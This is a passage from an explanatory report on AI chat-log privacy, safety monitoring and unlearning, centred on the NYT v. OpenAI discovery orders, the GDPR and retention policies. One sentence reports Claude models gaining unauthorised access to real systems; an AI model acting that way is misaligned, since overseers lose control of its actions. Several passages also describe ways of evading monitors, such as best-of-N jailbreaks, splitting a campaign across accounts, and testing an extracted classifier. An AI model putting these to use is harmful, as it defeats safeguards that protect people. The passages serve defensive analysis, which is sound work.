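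In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Its letter of 14 November describes the method as n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words, much as the simplest output filters do. The company argued that only a tiny share of the chats was relevant, and compared the demand to opening the email of Gmail users. The comparison is imperfect because Gmail users' email isn't written by Google, whereas the lawsuit concerns the half of every chat that OpenAI's model generated.

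Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversation logs in the sample. The parties disagreed over whether OpenAI had promised to produce them all, and Wang held that this did not matter. OpenAI had relied on *Concord v. Anthropic* for its sampling method, but the judge in that case had later ordered Anthropic to produce its entire sample of 5 million records. Wang wrote that OpenAI had not explained why she should follow that case on the sampling method but not on producing the whole sample.

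Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises his reasoning. Chats that contain none of the plaintiffs' text can still be relevant, including to OpenAI's own fair use defence. Evidence that nearly everyone uses ChatGPT for homework and code would help OpenAI, while evidence that many people use it to catch up on the news would help the newspapers. A search for copied sentences would not show how people use ChatGPT in either case. Stein also found no authority that required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative.

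Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side runs the search, the other cannot check whether it missed anything or try a different method. Exact matching would have missed close paraphrases, and OpenAI would have been selecting the evidence against itself. Still, the judges could have tried a compromise, such as having a neutral expert run searches for both sides. That would have exposed fewer private chats to the parties' own lawyers and consultants, but it would have caused more delay.

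### How well the safeguards protect users

Stein accepted that users have "sincere" privacy interests and considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. The reduction protects only people whose chats were left out of the sample, so the privacy of those in it depends on the other two safeguards.

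OpenAI had cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals ruling about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT users had voluntarily submitted their messages and nobody disputed that OpenAI had kept them lawfully. The distinction from wiretaps is fair, but the users gave their messages to OpenAI, not to a newspaper's lawyers. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users, and that Wang trusted anonymisation too much.

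De-identification software replaces names, phone numbers, passwords and similar details with placeholders. It works well on details with a fixed format, but free text can identify a person in other ways. For example, a user who mentions being head teacher of the only school on a small island may be identifiable without a name. OpenAI's chats are often long, sometimes over 5,000 words according to The Decoder, so they can contain many such clues.

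Aggressive redaction protects people better but can ruin the evidence. The newspapers later complained that OpenAI had made about 19 billion automatic redactions and left the sample almost unusable, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. That averages 950 redactions per chat. The filings also allege that the software hid the names of news outlets and reporters' bylines, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. This could plausibly have happened without bad intent, since software that removes people's names will also remove reporters' names. The loss matters because a byline is one of the easiest ways to recognise a copied article.

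The protective order safeguards private details the software misses by limiting access to the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their hired technical consultants, so the Times's own journalists cannot browse the chats. The plaintiffs may search the sample but may not copy or print irrelevant material (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). These rules make misuse punishable but do not prevent a security breach at a law firm or a consultant's office.

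### Eighty-eight million older chats

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to work out with the plaintiffs how to de-identify them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes her finding that OpenAI had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the plaintiffs' questioning by not properly preparing the employee who testified on its behalf.

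These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They could therefore show how often the unfiltered chatbot gave people copied text in normal use, which the studies of book extraction did not measure.

The newspapers say that OpenAI had the two collections before the lawsuit began and had already searched them for copied text while developing the filter. They say the company hid this for almost two years and told the court that such searches would be extremely difficult. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) asks the court to sanction OpenAI by finding that the logs contain substantial copying of news articles, barring the company from arguing otherwise, and telling the jury that it deleted billions of logs. OpenAI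 calls the allegations of hidden evidence false and says the publishers are trying to reach private chats unrelated to the case.

The jury instruction would be hard to obtain, because the federal rule on lost electronic evidence requires proof that a party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. Routine deletion alone does not meet that standard. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November the parties were still awaiting a ruling on whether the judge would decide the main claims without a trial.

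### What a provider learns from this

If the newspapers' account is right, OpenAI produced some of the most useful evidence against itself while trying to prevent copying, when its engineers searched a large sample of chats for copied text. Such a search is a normal part of building a good filter. A safety team that searches old chats for dangerous medical advice creates the same kind of record, which a lawyer for an injured user would want to see.

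Under American law, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Opponents usually can't object if it deleted logs on a fixed schedule before then, but deleting them afterwards can lead to sanctions. A provider that expects many lawsuits therefore has a reason to store little from the start. But it may then lack logs that could help its case by showing that copying was rare. Judge Stein noted that ordinary chats might support OpenAI's defence.

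The preservation order exempted accounts with zero data retention, which gave business customers a reason to choose those contracts. The programmer and blogger Willison called the order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI, since API customers might move to providers whose retention promises no court had overridden. Even zero data retention is not complete protection. In 2007 a federal magistrate in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to preserve user data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory, though Wang did not go that far with OpenAI.

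In November 2025, while fighting the order for 20 million chats, OpenAI said its long-term plans included client-side encryption, which would make conversations inaccessible "to anyone else, even OpenAI". The user's device holds the key, and the provider stores only scrambled text. A court could still order OpenAI to hand over the files, but they would be of little use to anyone without the keys.

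A model normally needs readable text to calculate a reply, so the chat would have to be readable somewhere for at least a moment, and a safety classifier could score it then. But reviewers could not search older chats for a newly discovered kind of misuse unless the provider had kept some other record. OpenAI said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems and send only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers.

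In the announcement, OpenAI described these features as in development and gave no release date, so this is evidence only of its plans. OpenAI also wrote that it was "accelerating" existing plans, and it cited criminals and foreign intelligence services among the threats to users' data, so the lawsuit may have sped up the work but probably did not start it. OpenAI had already made two smaller changes, setting up a separate archive for the preserved chats and a process to de-identify the chats it had to produce.

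### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the law to change as well. In June 2025 he called the newspapers' request inappropriate and said it set a bad precedent, in posts that IBTimes UK's *'AI Chats Should Be Private'* reproduces. He also proposed an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A legal privilege lets a person keep certain confidential conversations out of court. Creating one for AI would take a statute or a series of court rulings.

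The case for a privilege is that people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and may stop asking for help if strangers can read their chats. But doctors and lawyers owe professional duties to the people who confide in them, whereas OpenAI may use consumer chats to improve its models unless the user opts out. A privilege would also help providers most when a third party sues. The family of someone harmed by a chatbot's advice might be able to waive the privilege and use the chats as evidence, but the Times would need waivers from millions of users, so a strong privilege could hide most of the evidence of copying.

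A privilege against disclosure in court need not stop a provider from checking its own logs for misuse. It might even encourage providers to keep logs longer, because the logs would carry less legal risk. Encryption that shuts out the provider would hinder safety monitoring, even though both proposals address the same privacy complaint.

### Experts who can study real use but cannot publish it

The two production orders together cover 108 million chats. Few safety researchers get to study real conversations on that scale, and the plaintiffs' consultants were given access so they could look for newspaper articles. The same chats could show how often ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, gave dangerous medical advice or helped with a crime. If a consultant found such a pattern, the protective order would bar them from publishing it, and the rule against copying irrelevant material would make it hard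 even to document.

Some results may become public through expert reports and testimony, but they will be about copying. The de-identified sample would still be useful for safety research after the lawsuit ends, and OpenAI has already spent more than two months preparing it. However, Techdirt objected to giving the lawyers access because the people in those chats never agreed to it, and that objection would also apply to researchers.

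## Privacy limits on logging and safety monitoring

Court orders affect a provider's logs only occasionally. Day to day, privacy law and customer contracts limit what the provider may store and who may read it. European law permits safety monitoring but does not clearly define its limits. The firmest demands to store nothing have come from business customers.

### The legal basis for reading conversations

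A provider that stores Europeans' conversations to look for misuse usually relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. In a privacy policy, Anthropic has listed detecting and preventing misuse among its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's privacy regulators coordinate, published draft guidance on this legal basis in October 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft Guidelines on legitimate interest*, the company's interest must be lawful, precisely stated and present; the processing must be necessary for that interest; and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

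A provider that keeps every chat for 30 days to look for attempts to make biological weapons would easily meet the condition about its interest. Necessity is harder to show, because a regulator could ask why the provider doesn't scan chats as they arrive and keep only the suspicious ones. In the final balance, National Law Review reports, the Board counts extensive analysis of what people write against a security measure, and this provider would be reading millions of innocent chats to find a few dangerous ones.

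The GDPR doesn't set a fixed storage period, so a provider has to justify the one it chooses, and evidence would help. For example, if its reviewers typically discovered misuse campaigns after six weeks, it could defend keeping chats for longer than 30 days.

Processing data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life is harder to justify. The GDPR prohibits it unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and the list does not include legitimate interests. It does include explicit consent, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to give it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole collection. Almost any large chat log fits that description. The Court was more lenient with search engines in 2019, when it held that the prohibition applies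 to them only after a person asks them to remove a link. A chatbot provider could argue for similar treatment but could not be confident of getting it.

### Wiretap claims in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so plaintiffs often sue under wiretap laws written for telephone calls. Federal wiretap law generally lets a party to a conversation record it, which helps a provider whose users talk directly to its chatbot. California's law requires everyone's consent and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. This law poses the most risk to an AI company that handles conversations between a business and its customers.

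In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued because Google's AI had listened to and transcribed their calls. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. In August 2025, another California judge allowed a similar claim against ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone. Other judges have required evidence that the vendor actually used the data.

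Judge Chhabria, who also decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, read the California law more narrowly in October 2025. He ruled for a treatment clinic sued over Meta's tracking software because Meta had not read the messages while they were in transit. He also urged the legislature to rewrite the statute.

None of these rulings concerned safety monitoring, and the two against Google and ConverseNow only let the claims proceed, but the rulings still matter for how a provider designs its checks. Under Lin's test, a contract that bars the AI company from using the data is a good defence, which is a reason to adopt zero data retention. Under Chhabria's test, reading a stored copy later may be safer than scanning a message in transit. Under the GDPR, however, scanning immediately and deleting the text is preferable because the provider holds less personal data.

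### European rules that require logs

For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, the EU's AI Act requires some records that a privacy officer might prefer to delete. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

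Neither minimum applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

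Data protection law can also override both six-month minimums. The GDPR contains no general time limit that would clearly override them, so it will probably affect what is logged more than how long logs are kept. The Act requires a record of events, which need not be a full transcript. If a recruiter ranks applicants with a hosted model under zero data retention, the model's provider has no logs to keep, and the recruiter must keep its own.

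Most general chatbots are not subject to these duties, but another part of the same regulation gives their providers a reason to monitor now. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The regulation's recitals mention abuse detection as one possible safeguard and suggest that providers who control access through a platform could track and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". The recitals do not specify how long these providers may keep the evidence.

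### What the large providers keep

The providers' terms vary more by product than by company. The table's entries for consumer Claude plans and for Google reflect terms published in 2025.

| Service | Ordinary storage | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | If security or the law requires it |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | If the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or others from harm |
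| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years for flagged chats and seven for their classifier scores |
| Claude Fable models, business customers | At least 30 days by default | During a safety investigation, or if the law requires it |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default, which users can change | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
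| Gemini API, paid | 55 days, to detect violations | Not specified |

Zero data retention is available only to approved business customers. OpenAI requires them to apply for it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that it has never covered consumer ChatGPT plans. Even for approved customers, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for review because US law requires it to report them. Real-time checks also keep running under zero data retention, since a classifier can score a prompt and block it without anyone storing the text.

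### Mandatory retention for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The change applied on every platform. On Amazon's cloud service, for example, customers could not use such models unless they let Amazon retain data and share it with the model's provider, according to AWS.

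By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversation data. A few approved reviewers may open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A tamper-proof log records each access.

Regulated companies objected that they could not use the models with sensitive information, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). On 19 August, OpenAI publicly promised to keep zero data retention for its frontier models while testing a new way to monitor them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with that of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

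Within weeks Anthropic offered a compromise, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to hold the logs in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches them for misuse. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention remained the default when the company released Fable 5.2 in November, and that Anthropic can withdraw the temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse.

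Anthropic's safety argument for retention is sound, but it waived the rule for some customers, so it seems not to have considered the logs indispensable. It may have judged that a large bank with its own security team posed little risk. Losing such customers to OpenAI would also have been expensive.

### A misuse campaign spread over 90 days

To see what a log adds, suppose someone uses one account to prepare a cyberattack, sending two harmless-looking requests a day for 90 days. A classifier flags 20% of these requests as slightly suspicious, compared with 5% of ordinary requests. The service also has a million ordinary accounts that each send two requests a day.

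The provider cannot act on a single weak score, because 100,000 ordinary requests a day receive one. If it keeps a log, its software can count the suspicious requests from each account. Over 30 days, about 12 of the attacker's 60 requests look suspicious, compared with an average of three for an ordinary account. The table shows what happens if the software checks the 30-day log once a month and flags accounts whose count is above a threshold.

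| Record | Accounts flagged | Chance of catching the campaign | Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any with one suspicious request | Nearly 100% | Nearly all of the million |
| 30-day log | Any with 12 suspicious requests out of 60 | 91% | About 110 |
| 90-day log | Any with 22 suspicious requests out of 180 | Over 99% | About 110 |

Without a log, the provider technically flags the attacker but cannot distinguish the account from a million others. For identifying the attacker, having any log matters much more than extending it from 30 days to 90. The shorter log is a greater handicap in the investigation that follows. If a reviewer discovers the campaign on day 80, a 30-day log contains only the last 60 of its 160 requests.

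The attacker could defeat both counts by spreading the work over 20 accounts, each sending nine requests in 90 days, too few to stand out. The provider would then have to connect the accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar wording, so it would need to keep more detailed records as well as keep them for longer. Real users also vary more than the ones in this example. A computer security teacher might exceed the threshold every month, and a reviewer would need to read the requests to know why.

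### What a provider can catch without history

Real-time checks work best when one message contains the whole problem. A direct request for nerve agent instructions is dangerous whoever sends it, and so is an image that matches a known picture of child abuse. A provider can also keep a session in temporary memory and delete it when the session ends. That would let the provider notice an AI agent that carries on after the user tells it to stop.

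Other problems are visible only across a series of requests. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. If each has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 variations have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone using stolen login details may also send requests that are harmless in themselves but unlike what the real customer normally sends.

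Stored chats also let a provider correct its own mistakes. When staff learn of a new trick, they can search for earlier uses of it and check whether a classifier missed them. When a model itself misbehaves, investigators need a record of what it did. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### Clio's summaries and clusters

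Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the process. A small model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups the summaries into clusters by meaning, using numerical representations called embeddings, and discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A larger model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any description that could identify someone. An analyst might see a cluster about job application advice and its size, but not who applied for which job.

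Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented chats with known topics in the right category. Its accuracy was 84% on a separate set about harmful topics, which is the more relevant figure for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues also measured privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% in the summaries, and the final descriptions contained no such details.

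Those privacy results do not apply to safety investigations, because Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check for them. Authorised staff can also trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Investigators need this access because even a cluster of three accounts might matter, and the provider has to know which accounts to close. They used Clio this way to find a network of accounts generating keywords to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation in the network broke Anthropic's rules.

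Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and had wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. But Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single extreme case. It also leaves out trusted organisations with zero data retention. Its labels can be wrong, and when Anthropic let outside teams use the tool, it found that these errors are hard to catch if nobody can read the chats.

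*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could get private information out of Clio's published descriptions. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. An attacker who could add chats to the system and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

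Anthropic had Imperial College London audit its outside research pilot, and the testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who plant chats and then read the published results. They concede that an attack on the live service might require millions of planted conversations, and their attack's success rate fell as the number of chats grew. Their result is a good reason to limit who sees the descriptions, but it is weak evidence of how often a real attack would work.

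A mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy would give stronger protection. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no one person's chat can noticeably change the result. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to written descriptions. It would also hinder safety investigators, who may need to find one person's chat.

### Scores without text, and logs the provider cannot read

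The count in the 90-day example uses only classifier scores, so a provider could delete the text at once, keep the scores for 90 days and catch the single-account campaign just as often. But with only an account number and a suspicious total, it couldn't tell the attacker from the security teacher. It also couldn't rescore old requests with a better classifier or compare wording across 20 accounts. The scores would still be personal data as long as they were linked to an account, and a label such as "possible self-harm" might count as health data.

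OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, keeps the text of conversations but prevents OpenAI's staff from reading it. The text stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can decrypt it. Automated software examines related conversations together. If it finds a likely threat, OpenAI learns the category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can still take enforcement action, and the customer can choose to share the text in an appeal.

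Anthropic's version sends the alerts to the customer, whose own staff review them. This works well if a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to know, but badly if the customer is a front company for the attacker, because it could simply report nothing wrong. The provider would therefore still need its real-time classifiers and checks on who its customers are. Separate storage could also make it harder to spot one group working through several customers' accounts. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate.

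In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes confidential computing, among other techniques, to protect the text while the monitoring software reads it. The processor decrypts the data only inside an isolated area of memory, and customers can verify which program is running there. Tetali acknowledges that appeals, incidents and software updates are difficult to handle under this design.

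A provider could also run the safety check on the user's device and receive only the result. Apple announced such a system in 2021 to detect known child abuse images in photos being uploaded to iCloud. It planned to involve human reviewers only after about 30 matches, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from Apple's phones and made harmless images that produced false matches. Privacy groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. An attacker could likewise extract a chatbot classifier from a phone and test prompts against it offline until one passed.

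### Does privacy protection make monitoring worse?

The argument that privacy law prevents safety teams from seeing misuse has some merit. A cautious lawyer who reads the Court of Justice's ruling on mixed data will recommend keeping logs only briefly, which helps people who plan a slow campaign of misuse. The example also shows that a provider can do little with weak signals if it keeps no records.

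So far, the GDPR has not stopped the large providers from keeping logs. By default, OpenAI stores API traffic for up to 30 days, and Anthropic stores traffic to its most capable models for at least 30 days. Their records have complete gaps only where a customer's contract provides for zero data retention. Customers seek this term partly because of privacy law, since hospitals and banks have their own confidentiality duties, and partly to protect trade secrets.

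Limiting logging and human review also has safety benefits. Clio's analysis found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, possibly because these requests contain so many personal details. Without limits on human review, strangers would read those applications. Thieves can steal a large log, and courts can order its disclosure, as they did with OpenAI's. People who distrust a provider can also run an open-weight model themselves, unmonitored, so extensive retention could reduce the share of AI use that safety teams can see.

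No provider has published how many campaigns it caught only because it had kept logs, so the size of these effects is unknown. Anthropic could compare misuse of the Fable models under 30-day retention with misuse under its temporary exemption. The comparison would be imperfect, since the company chose which customers were eligible for the exemption and would miss some misuse without stored conversations.

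## Deleting personal data and copyrighted works from a trained model

A provider cannot simply delete a memorised address from a trained model, because the weights that produce the address also help produce everything else the model writes. European law may still require the provider to remove the address, but that depends first on whether the weights contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about that.

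### Do the weights contain personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that large language models do not store personal data. The paper uses the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A model splits the name into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how likely one fragment is to follow another. The commissioner argued that a fragment like "ller" identifies nobody, unlike a library card number, which is personal data for anyone who can look up the cardholder in the library's database. On this view, storing a model falls outside the GDPR, and people can demand correction or erasure only of a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The commissioner also concluded that a company may use a model that its developer trained unlawfully.

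Whether a model that stores a name as fragments contains personal data depends on whether it can reproduce those fragments in the right order. A text file also stores a name as letters that occur in thousands of other words, and it contains personal data because the letters are in a particular order. If storage as fragments were enough to rule out personal data, text files would not contain any either.

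The commissioner's second argument is better. Under the Court of Justice's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and the commissioner doubts that extraction attacks meet this test. Researchers reported an attack that cost only $200 for 25 million queries, but the commissioner points out that they also needed expertise, time and nine terabytes of comparison data. However, people who want to check for their own address don't need comparison data, because they already know the address.

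The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took a different view five months later. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting a person's data directly from the weights is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of a query revealing that data, whether or not the user wanted it. Authorities have to judge both likelihoods case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

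The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", but it applies the test to every person in the training data. If a model trained on the details of 100 million people memorised those of one person in a million, 100 people could still show that the model isn't anonymous.

Denmark's data protection authority, like Hamburg's, had taken the position that a model is not itself personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees with both, arguing that memorised data can make the model personal data. The Board's opinion carries more weight with national authorities than Hamburg's paper, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

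The Board's test for anonymity is harder to meet for an open-weight model. An output filter makes a query less likely to extract personal data but may do nothing against someone with direct access to the weights. The Board also accepts that a model open to unknown attackers may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. A developer could therefore have a good claim that an internal model is anonymous and lose that claim by publishing the weights.

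### What a regulator could order

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the Board thinks an authority can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem, and what is technically and financially feasible. An authority is therefore unlikely to order a developer to erase its main model over a minor violation.

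Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. The European Data Protection Board lists it only as one of the optional measures that can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interests. For example, a developer could let people report memorised data and then assess unlearning techniques to address their claims. The Board also lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", without preferring removal to suppression.

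Developers that broke the law during training have a stronger reason to remove the data. The Board considers that if such a developer makes the model anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to operating the model and the earlier violation should not affect its later use. A filter could not make the model anonymous while the data remained extractable from the weights.

### Italy's order to correct or erase

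Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data in March 2023. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a press release of 12 April, one condition for lifting the restriction was a tool that would let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements about themselves corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data. OpenAI restored the service after introducing a way to request erasure, but said correction was impossible for the time being, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*.

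OpenAI gave a fuller answer in November 2023, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarises. OpenAI said that it corrected false statements where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of replies. It had also trained its GPT models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, except about public figures. These measures do not establish that the information was removed from the weights, because fine-tuning can teach a model to avoid a statement that it could still produce.

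In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It accused the company of failing to notify it of a data breach, identify a legal basis before training, inform people properly, check users' ages and run a campaign it had ordered earlier. The Garante did not order OpenAI to change or delete a model.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge found no legal basis for treating them differently.

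ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) stresses that the court did not examine the alleged violations, which the Irish authority will presumably take up. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record so far in its title as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors".

### Complaints about invented facts

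The Irish authority also has two complaints from the privacy group noyb. The first concerns the wrong date of birth that OpenAI could block but not correct. noyb also objects in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) that OpenAI cannot say where its data about a person comes from. Austria's authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the case as pending in Ireland.

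The second, more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the story gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model.

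OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it had since improved the accuracy of that version of ChatGPT by adding web search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. But it argues that the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as well as data it shares, and that Holmen could be sure of erasure only if OpenAI retrained the entire model. noyb still listed the case as pending about 20 months after filing it.

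Retraining might not help Holmen, because the murder story presumably wasn't in any training document. The model generated it the same way it generates true statements, and a retrained model could generate another false story. Unlearning methods need examples of what to remove, so they are much better suited to removing a memorised address than an invented crime. Web search is probably the better remedy, because it gives the model accurate text to work from, but Holmen still has no ruling on whether this remedy satisfies the law.

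Some complaints may never produce a precedent on what a provider must remove from a model, because a settlement can satisfy the person who complained without setting one. A May 2025 document from the Data Protection Commission (2025) deals with a Dutch complaint against OpenAI under the EU guidelines on amicable settlements.

### American orders to destroy models

US regulators have gone further than European ones, though only with smaller and more specialised systems. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used its users' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It also had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2022 the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for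 children, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar duty in 2023 over its facial recognition system.

All three companies agreed to the orders, so no court tested the FTC's power to impose them. The remedy is much easier to apply to a face-matching system with one source of data than to a chatbot trained on millions of sources. Destroying a general-purpose model because one set of its training data was collected unlawfully would also take it away from every user who had nothing to do with the violation.

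Copyright law offers a separate route to deletion. Under the US Copyright Act, a court may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies in its final judgment. In its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. Whether the statute covers a model depends on whether its weights are a copy, which is unresolved. Even if they are, the judge could choose damages or a licence fee instead, because the statute does not require destruction.

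In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by a group of authors, by paying $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from those files, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. The settlement did not require it to destroy or retrain any model.

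The authors had little chance of getting more, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. The settlement therefore removes the pirated library but not whatever the models learned from it. It covers only past conduct, and authors can still sue over infringing outputs.

### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove a book or a person's data is to delete every copy from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, repeating the training would cost about $62 million, and it would take 16,000 processors about 80 days. A provider could collect a year's deletion requests and leave the data out of its next model, but people would wait months for a result and the old model would stay unchanged.

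Sharded training reduces the computation needed for each deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues described a version in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into S separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, for example by a vote. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, using about 1/S of the data. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the work further. On two small classification tasks, deletion was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining.

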